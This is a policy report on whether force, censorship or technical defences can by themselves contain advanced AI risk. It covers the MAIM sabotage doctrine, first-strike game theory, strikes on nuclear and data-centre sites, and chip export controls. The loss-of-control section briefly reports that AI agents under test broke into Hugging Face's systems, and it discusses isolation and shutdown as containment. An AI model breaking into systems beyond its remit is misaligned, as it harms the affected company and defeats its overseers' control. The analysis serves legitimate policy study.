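# Can military force, censorship or technical protection alone contain the risks of advanced AI?

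## The question and the three kinds of measure

Containing artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping a dangerous capability, or the harm it does, within set limits. Governments and companies attempt this in three ways: they use force, threats, espionage and trade restrictions against other parties' AI; they restrict information; and they put technical defences around AI models and around anything an attacker might use a model against. The question is whether military force, censorship or technical protection could by itself contain the risks of advanced AI.

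The working answer, which this report tests, is no. Each kind of measure can stop particular people from doing particular things, mostly for a limited time, but each fails to address at least one large source of harm. This answer could be wrong if some measure prevents much more in practice than it seems to on paper. It could also be wrong if delay is enough, because a measure that holds for only a year could still prevent most of the harm if banks, hospitals and software makers use the time well. The evidence comes partly from AI and partly from older technologies, such as nuclear weapons, cryptography and research on dangerous viruses, where enough years have passed to see how control worked out.

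### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers train it on very large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Whenever it makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units of its network. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

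Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into this process. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and they also use "compute" for the chips and data centres that do the work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, but the finished weights are a file that costs next to nothing to copy. Much of the difficulty of containment comes from this difference in cost. A government can see a data centre and count its chips, but a copy of the weights fits on ordinary storage and can cross a border unnoticed.

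A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago can still do everything it could do then, although it is no longer considered a frontier model. Rules that apply only to frontier models therefore stop covering older models as newer ones surpass them.

Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues write that these models have large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. They also note that a developer cannot recall the weights after release, that users can remove the built-in safeguards more easily, and that the model then runs where nobody monitors it.

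An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only if a person follows it, but an agent acts on its own output, so people have less time to step in before a failure does damage.

Dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an example from 2022. Researchers changed an AI system for finding new medicines to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX. These were designs, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals. But the useful system and the dangerous one differed only in what they rewarded, so nobody could have banned one and kept the other by looking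 at the technology alone.

### Three kinds of measure

State security measures are force, threats of force, espionage and export controls that a state uses against another party's AI. For example, a customs officer enforces export controls by holding back AI chips when the exporter has no licence. An extreme example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance.

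Content controls limit what people may publish, what models may learn or output, and what AI-made material anyone may show. A mild example is the "made with AI" label a video platform puts under a clip. Stronger examples are a journal printing a paper on a virus without its methods section, or a developer removing such papers from the training data. "Censorship" describes only the harshest of these measures.

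Protective measures are technical defences applied to a model or to its possible targets. Measures applied to the model include security against theft, isolation from the internet, and training to refuse harmful requests. Measures applied to the targets include repairing software and screening orders for dangerous materials. A familiar example is a phone update that fixes a security flaw before thieves find it.

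The groups partly overlap. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make nerve gas, the rule about what it may say is a content control, and the mechanism that enforces it is a protective measure. Either can fail on its own. Users may easily get round the mechanism that enforces a sensible rule, and a robust mechanism may enforce a foolish rule.

A more useful way to distinguish the three kinds is by whose cooperation they need. State security measures are meant to work against a party that does not cooperate at all. Content controls depend on publishers, platforms and developers whom a government can reach or persuade. Protective measures need only the cooperation of whoever owns the model or the target, so they are the easiest to start but protect only what careful owners look after.

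### Four sources of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They wrote with over 100 experts, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier sorted risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A race between companies or states encourages carelessness, which can end in stolen model weights, an accident or a war. For judging containment, it is more useful to ask who or what does the harm, because that determines which measure could hinder it. There are four possibilities: criminals or terrorists, a rival state, the AI system itself, and ordinary users who break no rule.

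Misuse by criminals or terrorists has the most evidence behind it, though the quality is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but that there is no systematic data on how common they are. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general AI models in their operations. Evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds people back. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard, developers and the government AI institutes of Britain and the United States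 now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. That is a judgement about what could happen, and the paper records no such attack.

A rival state differs from a criminal group more in means than in intent. It may have its own chips, laboratories and engineers, and no foreign police force can arrest it. Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Cambridge count hostile states among the actors AI could strengthen. The same article says the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models capable of enabling highly sophisticated attacks on governments and critical infrastructure could appear within months. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that automated weapons and cyberattacks could escalate before any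 human intervenes. Each state regards its own programme as defence and its rival's as a threat, and a measure that contains one state's AI may speed up another's.

Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of scientists, took up the subject in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* in September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The panel puts no probability or date on a severe loss of control, but it notes that stopping those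 agents does not prove that people will keep control over more capable ones. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, names three conditions for losing control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

Ordinary, permitted use of AI does harm without any attacker or malfunctioning agent. For example, an employer may lawfully replace junior staff with a model, or a lonely user may talk to an AI companion every evening. Bengio and colleagues find no effect on overall employment in the early data, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of those users show patterns of increased loneliness. Ordinary use also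 does harm when someone trusts a fact that a model fabricated or runs flawed code that it wrote. In a United Nations press release of July 2026, the UN envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, warns that where countries lack skills, data and institutions, AI can widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them in mind.

The table shows what each kind of measure could touch in principle.

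| Source of harm | State security measures | Content controls | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Partly: fewer chips and stolen weights reach them | Yes, while the dangerous knowledge is still scarce | Yes: refusals, monitoring of accounts, repair of targets |
| Use by a rival state | Yes: export controls, espionage, sabotage | Partly: secrecy can slow the rival down | Partly: security against theft, stronger targets |
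| Loss of control | Only by halting another party's project | Little: a model may learn less that is dangerous | Yes: isolation, monitoring, shutdown |
| Ordinary permitted use | No | Partly: labels, limits on some outputs | Little: mainly fewer errors |

State security measures target foreign threats. A government that bombs a foreign data centre or cuts off its supplies does not prevent an agent from misbehaving in a laboratory at home, and it may make that accident more likely if fear of the rival makes its own developers hurry. Protective measures, by contrast, cover only a developer's own systems, so a company that guards its weights perfectly can still have no influence on a model that another state trains for itself.

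In the loss-of-control row, isolation changes one of Bengio's three conditions, the environment, and selecting the training data may reduce another, capability. Neither corrects the third, the goal. If a system is harmless only because it cannot get out, its containment must remain good enough as the system improves. The UN panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

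The last row is nearly empty for a different reason. Containment enforces limits, and permitted use stays within them. A society that wants less of this harm has to change what it permits or help the people harmed. Taxes, labour law and schooling do more to achieve this than any of the three kinds of measure.

### What "alone" means

Few authors claim that military force, censorship or technical protection alone is enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks for public oversight of developers, stronger cyber defence and international collaboration on the pace of development. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain wants research into containment mechanisms alongside binding rules and international verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a party keeps to a rule. The institute also regards the AI "kill switch"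 as a metaphor and not yet as proven engineering, as Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* (2026) reports.

The better test is how much each kind of measure achieves without the other two and without agreement between states. "Alone" here refers to a kind of measure, not a single device. Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth, in which a developer layers several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still work. A company that combines refusals, monitoring and isolation in this way still relies on protective measures alone.

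Assuming no international agreement is also close to the real situation. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but reached no agreement on slowing development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026). Bengio argues in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that an international agreement is in the rational interest of states, because each wants the others to follow rules. He may well be right. Until such an agreement exists, governments have to rely on measures they can take by themselves, so it matters how far those measures can contain the risks.

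No historical case cleanly tests one measure alone, because states that restrict exports also keep secrets and lock their laboratories. Separating the effects takes judgement, and asking the same four questions about every case keeps that judgement consistent: what did the measure stop, for how long, what harm or burden did it impose, and what could it not reach?

A measure should be credited only with stopping what would have happened without it, however much it forbids. Withholding a recipe stops nobody if any university library has it. Bengio and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they define the marginal risk of releasing a model as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is also easy to underestimate a measure, because an attack that never took place leaves few traces, and a government that has sabotaged a rival's project seldom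 publishes the results.

Most controls delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, so the length of the delay matters. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society can prepare. OpenAI describes the present as such a period for computer security, a "defender's window" in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere have equally good tools. The value of an eighteen-month delay depends largely on whether people repair their software during that time.

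These measures can cost money, reduce trade, prevent research and suppress speech, and a threat of force can start a war. A measure often harms people other than those it protects. If governments banned open-weight models, for example, the largest developers would lose little, while small companies and universities in poorer countries would lose the models they can afford to study and adapt.

Finally, a measure may work as designed and still not reach some people, places or copies. An export ban does not cover chips a buyer already owns, a publisher that withholds information cannot stop a foreign journal from printing it, and a developer that tightens the safeguards on its next model cannot change the weights people have already downloaded.

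## Threatening and striking AI data centres

The most forceful way to contain another country's AI is to destroy the machines it runs on, or to make that country's government expect that someone will. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time. The plan describes what governments would do, and should threaten to do, if a rival seemed close to building superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

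### Why a state would sabotage a rival

A government that learns a rival is building a superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival whether or not the rival can control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it may give the rival weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps even a way to disable other countries' nuclear arsenals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the government to act before the project finishes. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would take no comfort from such assurances by the United States.

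"Superintelligence Strategy" identifies an "intelligence recursion" as the most worrying development. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, and each generation designs the next. A country whose research suddenly ran at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. The paper also describes a recursion as a likely route to loss of control, because people would be supervising least when the systems were changing fastest.

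According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the first to build superintelligence would dominate, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. A government also has to believe in the danger before it will fight over it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect a rival's superintelligence to disempower it. He adds that the Chinese establishment may find such speculative futures hard to take seriously.

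Under MAIM, a state's options against a rival's AI project form a ladder that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which a hacker or a bribed employee might corrupt a training run to make the model worse. Above that are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down before a physical attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder, with the chip supply chain as a further target, and suggests that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default.

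Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks would work at present. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings whose size and heat output make them hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. But MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of it than people ask of MAD, because it only has to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they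 can verify.

The threat can keep the peace in the meantime only if each side can see what the other is building and has the means to disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats both as things governments could deliberately increase. The proposal also asks states to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to work towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A government following this policy would deliberately leave its most valuable research partly exposed, which is unusual in security policy.

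The strategy does not rely on deterrence alone. Its second part is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other reckless actors, largely through export controls on AI chips. Its third is competitiveness, which means building up a country's own AI strength so that it does not fall behind. Threatening Beijing or Washington does not stop a small group with a stolen model, so the strategy needs the other two parts even if the threat works perfectly.

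### The arithmetic of a first strike

A simple model from game theory shows what a threat of sabotage would have to achieve. It comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper on why competitors might release a dangerous technology that all of them fear. The paper is mainly about the race to build advanced AI, which Tan contrasts with a nuclear standoff. The nuclear case is the easier one to follow. One state considers a surprise attack on another's arsenal, and the calculation needs four quantities:

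- V is what the attacker gains if the strike disarms the rival.
- I is the cost of mounting the strike, which the attacker pays whatever happens.
- D is the damage the attacker suffers from retaliation if the strike fails.
- p is the chance that the strike succeeds in disarming the rival.

On average, an attacker can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. If it waits, both countries survive and nothing changes, so Tan gives waiting a value of zero. The attacker is indifferent between the two when they are equal, which happens at

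V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

This is the first-strike threshold, the size of prize above which a strike is worth the risk. Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by mounting the strike and would lose 100 to retaliation. If p = 0.5, the threshold is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102, so the prize would have to be worth more than everything retaliation could destroy. If p = 0.9, the threshold falls to (1 + 10)/0.9, or about 12. Fear of retaliation restrains the attacker in both cases, but a weapon that makes disarming strikes this much more reliable removes most of that restraint.

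This is also why people worry about what superintelligence might do to nuclear deterrence. Delaney looks at one speculative way to undermine it, using swarms of miniature drones to block an enemy's missile launchers, and thinks it is unlikely to succeed completely. Dozens of warheads might still be left for retaliation.

Tan's main model describes a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so the country that deploys first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I, the same formula as for the nuclear attacker. Here V is the value of the finished system, p is now the chance that it does what its makers intend, D is the loss from a global catastrophe if it does not, and I is the cost of deploying it.

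In the nuclear case, a country that waits is safe. Tan assumes that in the AI race, if one country waits, the other deploys, and any resulting catastrophe hits both. The country that waited gets none of the prize and still faces an expected loss of (1 − p)D. It would face the same expected loss if it deployed, so the loss cancels out, and the threshold for deploying, V = I/p, does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

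| Chance of success (p) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy first in the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 12 | about 1.1 |

*With I = 1 and D = 100 in both cases.*

A country with no rival would deploy only if the prize were at least as large as the one the nuclear attacker needs to strike, because the two calculations are the same. Tan calls the gap between that threshold and the lower threshold in the race the "suicide region". If the prize is 50 and the odds of catastrophe are even, deploying first brings an average loss of 26, so a country with no rival would leave the system switched off. But waiting while a rival deploys brings an average loss of 50. Each country therefore does better by deploying first, even though both would prefer that neither deployed. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

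The result depends on two assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. The first is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second-place country received a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deploying would double, and with an equal split there would be no reason to hurry. The second is that the rival will certainly deploy if you do not. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the decision before the race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the feared catastrophe is worse than losing the first-mover advantage.

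MAIM is meant to change the second assumption. Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it can be added by letting q be the chance that a country that waits can stop its rival from deploying. The expected loss from waiting then falls to (1 − q)(1 − p)D, and the threshold for deploying first becomes (I + q(1 − p)D)/p. With even odds of catastrophe, the threshold is 2 if sabotage never works, 52 if it works half the time, and 102 if it always works. Reliable sabotage would therefore restore the full restraint of the nuclear standoff. This calculation leaves out losses from the sabotage itself, including any war it starts, but it shows why so much of the argument over MAIM is about whether a state could detect a dangerous project in time and stop it.

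### Objections and replies

#### Observing a rival's progress

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and data centres. Better algorithms can matter just as much but are much harder to see from outside. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, at a considerably lower cost than comparable American models, senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

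States could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Sabotage would then start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new model design until it is too late. Arnold adds that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets in order to overtake it, so spying could itself make the race worse.

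Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Governments would spy on and misread each other even without MAIM. Under MAIM, they would at least have a reason to agree on inspections and other ways of checking.

The reply is partly fair, since a plan is not to blame for a danger that exists without it. But MAIM needs good information more than most plans do, because governments would have to act on what they find. Better information may not solve the problem either. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when each side can see that the other is far from finished. Near the end, the slower country would see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

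#### Deciding what should trigger an attack

A threat works best when the other side knows what will set it off. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that the plan's red line, the point at which sabotage would begin, is both too late and too vague. It is too late because fully automated AI research is about the last stage at which anyone could still react, and too vague because progress towards that stage is gradual. A company might let AI write a little more of its code each month and check the AI's experiments a little less often, without any single month's change seeming to justify war.

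MIRI also argues that the proposal's reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. Without them, the threat is not very convincing. States could instead threaten targets that are easier to identify, including ones with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that would be close to blackmail.

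Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work despite imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to step in.

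The power grid is a weak comparison. Everyone would notice if it went down, and the argument afterwards would be about who had done it. But even a foreign company's own managers might disagree about whether it has handed over its research to machines. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a clear moment. He expects it to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, states have less reason to fear sudden domination, but it is also harder to say when they should attack.

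#### Delay instead of defeat

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good version after an attack. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to reach many different machines run by different organisations, and operators could switch off the power once they noticed. In the strategy exercises that the MIRI essay describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but spying, cyberattacks and air strikes, in any combination, only slowed development. MIRI calls this a limited sample. Governments may also behave differently from the players in a war game.

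A 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in part, makes a related objection. A country whose AI project is under threat of attack may as well carry on, because giving up the project means losing it for certain, while the attack might fail or never come.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the race. It could deter a rival from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and make it spend money on protection instead of research. A rival that continued despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions.

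These benefits would be real, but they amount to a slower and more expensive race, which is much less than the assured malfunction in the plan's name. The value of slowing the race depends on the length of the delay. If China and the United States are only months apart, a setback of a few months could change which country develops the capability first without much affecting when it is developed.

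#### Fortified data centres

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if a country protects its AI projects so well that hackers and spies cannot get in, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. With no milder options left, the next crisis would start at a much more dangerous level, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unlikely in the near term, because protecting everything would take a long time and hold back the country that tried it. They also want states to treat heavy fortification as a warning sign in itself. A country that rejected talks and inspections while fortifying would confirm its rival's fears.

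Several researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to cripple it with a surprise attack. In his view, nuclear peace rested on weapons that would survive a first strike, and a system that encourages first strikes reverses this logic. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise bases its plan on making the AI industry more resilient.

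Mazarr thinks a well-protected data centre removes a reason for war, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it could create one. Which view is right depends largely on what the rival believes the data centre is for. Protection reassures a rival that expects ordinary competition, but a rival that expects the other side to gain permanent dominance will see protection as preparation for that.

#### The risk of war

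The RAND commentary's most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent, an argument Mazarr repeats in his later essay. Neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. Leaders would still have to watch each other constantly for signs of a breakthrough, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

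Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates the tensions that critics blame on the plan, and would do so even without it. They consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression, and sabotage a form of self-defence against it. They argue that without agreed steps and regular communication, frightened governments would attack earlier and with less warning. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

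Both sides agree that governments might panic, but they disagree about whether an explicit threat would make panic more or less likely. Clear steps could well prevent some misunderstandings. But a government that has announced what it will do at a certain point finds it harder to do nothing when that point comes, particularly if the evidence is poor and its public is watching. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI progress at all, while they keep investing and improve their intelligence gathering. He admits that the two do not trust each other enough for promises to be sufficient.

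No state has publicly put MAIM into practice, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would work. The closest evidence comes from attempts to stop nuclear programmes by force.

### Three attempts to stop a nuclear programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France but had not yet started operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never ran it.

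Historians disagree about how the raid affected Iraq's nuclear programme as a whole. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm commitment, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much more support. That programme turned to enriching uranium, which Iraq could do in buildings that attracted less attention than a reactor. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq lost its plutonium route and still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

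Both claims may be true. The raid may have closed off one path while giving Iraq a stronger reason to find another, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The worrying part for AI is that Iraq's programme became harder to see. Israel knew where the reactor was, but the rest of the world learned the extent of the later secret programme only when inspectors arrived in 1991. An AI developer that loses a large, obvious data centre would have the same reason to make the next one harder to find.

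Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was a quieter attempt. It got into the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Iran had lost about 1,000 centrifuges. MIRI puts the loss at about 11% of those the worm could have reached.

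Estimates of the delay vary. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found from international inspectors' figures that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during that period. Both can be true, because a programme can grow and still be smaller than it would have been. But the officials had an interest in the operation looking successful. Iran replaced the broken machines, and the inspectors' figures show at least that the operation did not stop enrichment.

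In June 2025 governments moved from cyberattacks to bombing. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed the plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. According to a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence, the strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at up to two years.

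The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, later estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. After the attacks Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The bombing severely damaged buildings and machines that Iran would need years to replace, but it also left the outside world knowing much less about what remained. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

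Hendrycks and Khoja chose this case as their comparison for MAIM, and it supports them in one respect. It shows that determined states will use force against a programme they see as a threat to their survival, and that they can destroy expensive facilities deep inside another country. But it also shows that a state that relies on force may have to use it repeatedly, with less information each time, and that the target can strike back. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, so an American president who considered bombing Chinese data centres would face the full value of D in the first-strike formula.

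Nuclear programmes should also be easier to stop in this way than AI. Enriched uranium takes years to produce, and nobody can copy it. An AI developer whose data centre burns down may still have the most valuable result of its work stored elsewhere.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to attack data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon reported direct hits on two facilities in the Emirates and damage to one in Bahrain from a nearby strike. It said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The company advised customers in the region to move their work to data centres elsewhere.

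The strikes confirm part of the case for MAIM. A data centre is a large building that cannot move, and it depends on power and cooling that an attacker can disrupt without destroying every computer inside. Cloud companies usually divide a region's machines among several sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. That protects against a fire or a power cut, but much less against an enemy who can hit two sites on the same day. Iran did this with drones, which cost far less than the buildings they hit.

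But Iran was fighting a regional war, not trying to stop the development of frontier AI. The data centres served businesses and public bodies in the Gulf, and the attack is not evidence that any developer lost or had to abandon a frontier model. The targets were also close to Iran. Data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be far harder to reach, and an attacker would have to hit a great many of them at nearly the same time to stop an entire country's AI development.

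Another difficulty, as Amazon's advice to its customers illustrates, is that much of what runs in one data centre can run in another. For some customers, moving mainly means copying files. Moving a large training run takes more effort than moving a company's website, because it needs thousands of closely connected advanced chips. Even so, a developer with several sites and saved copies of its work would lose time and equipment but could then continue.

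### Copies, methods and scattered computers

Force works best against AI before a model has finished training. During training, the chips have to stay together, use a great deal of power and are hard to replace. Afterwards, the model's weights are a file that can be copied. A government that bombs the data centre a week later destroys the chips, but copies may already be in other cities or countries, and running a finished model takes far fewer computers than training it. If the developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of copies in private hands, many of them in countries the attacker has no quarrel with.

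This is one reason why MIRI would move the red line to a much earlier stage, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier for other states to observe and happen before there is anything to copy. The earlier line would have a serious drawback, because the same chips and buildings serve medicine, science and ordinary business, and MIRI accepts that some of the benefits of advanced AI would come later. A threat of force would then be closer to enforcing an arms treaty than to MAIM.

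Methods are even harder to destroy. Researchers publish many of their techniques, and engineers who know the rest take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Iraq rebuilt its nuclear effort after the Osirak strike because its scientists were still there. A strike could kill researchers, as Israel's attacks in Iran killed nuclear scientists, but trying to kill everyone who knows how to train a language model would be a crime, and no state could succeed.

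Large data centres may also become less useful as targets. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make them unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Arnold writes that at least a dozen American laboratories already work on frontier models, many of them at more than one location. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less centralisation, but Arnold objects that these tools do not yet exist and may come too late.

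Military force abroad also cannot replace an emergency shutdown when an AI agent escapes at home. It is of equally little use against a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a few rented computers in a friendly country, where the realistic response is to call the local police.

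## Export controls on AI chips

Instead of bombing a rival's data centres, a government can try to restrict the rival's access to chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run the most capable AI models, and of machines for making those chips. Unlike air strikes, export controls kill nobody, and a government can tighten or relax them by changing the rules. There is also much better evidence for judging export controls, which have been in force for four years, than for judging threats of sabotage, where people rely on war games and comparisons with Iran.

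### Why chips are the best chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous activity cannot do without. A capable AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms or work them out for themselves, but computing power requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture and deliver. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern: outsiders can detect the large, power-hungry data centres that training requires, sellers can refuse chips to particular buyers, regulators can count the chips, and very few companies supply them.

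Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and AMD, also American, designs many of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory. China cannot make enough of it, and American rules have restricted China's access to it since December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says these rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

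### Four years of changing rules

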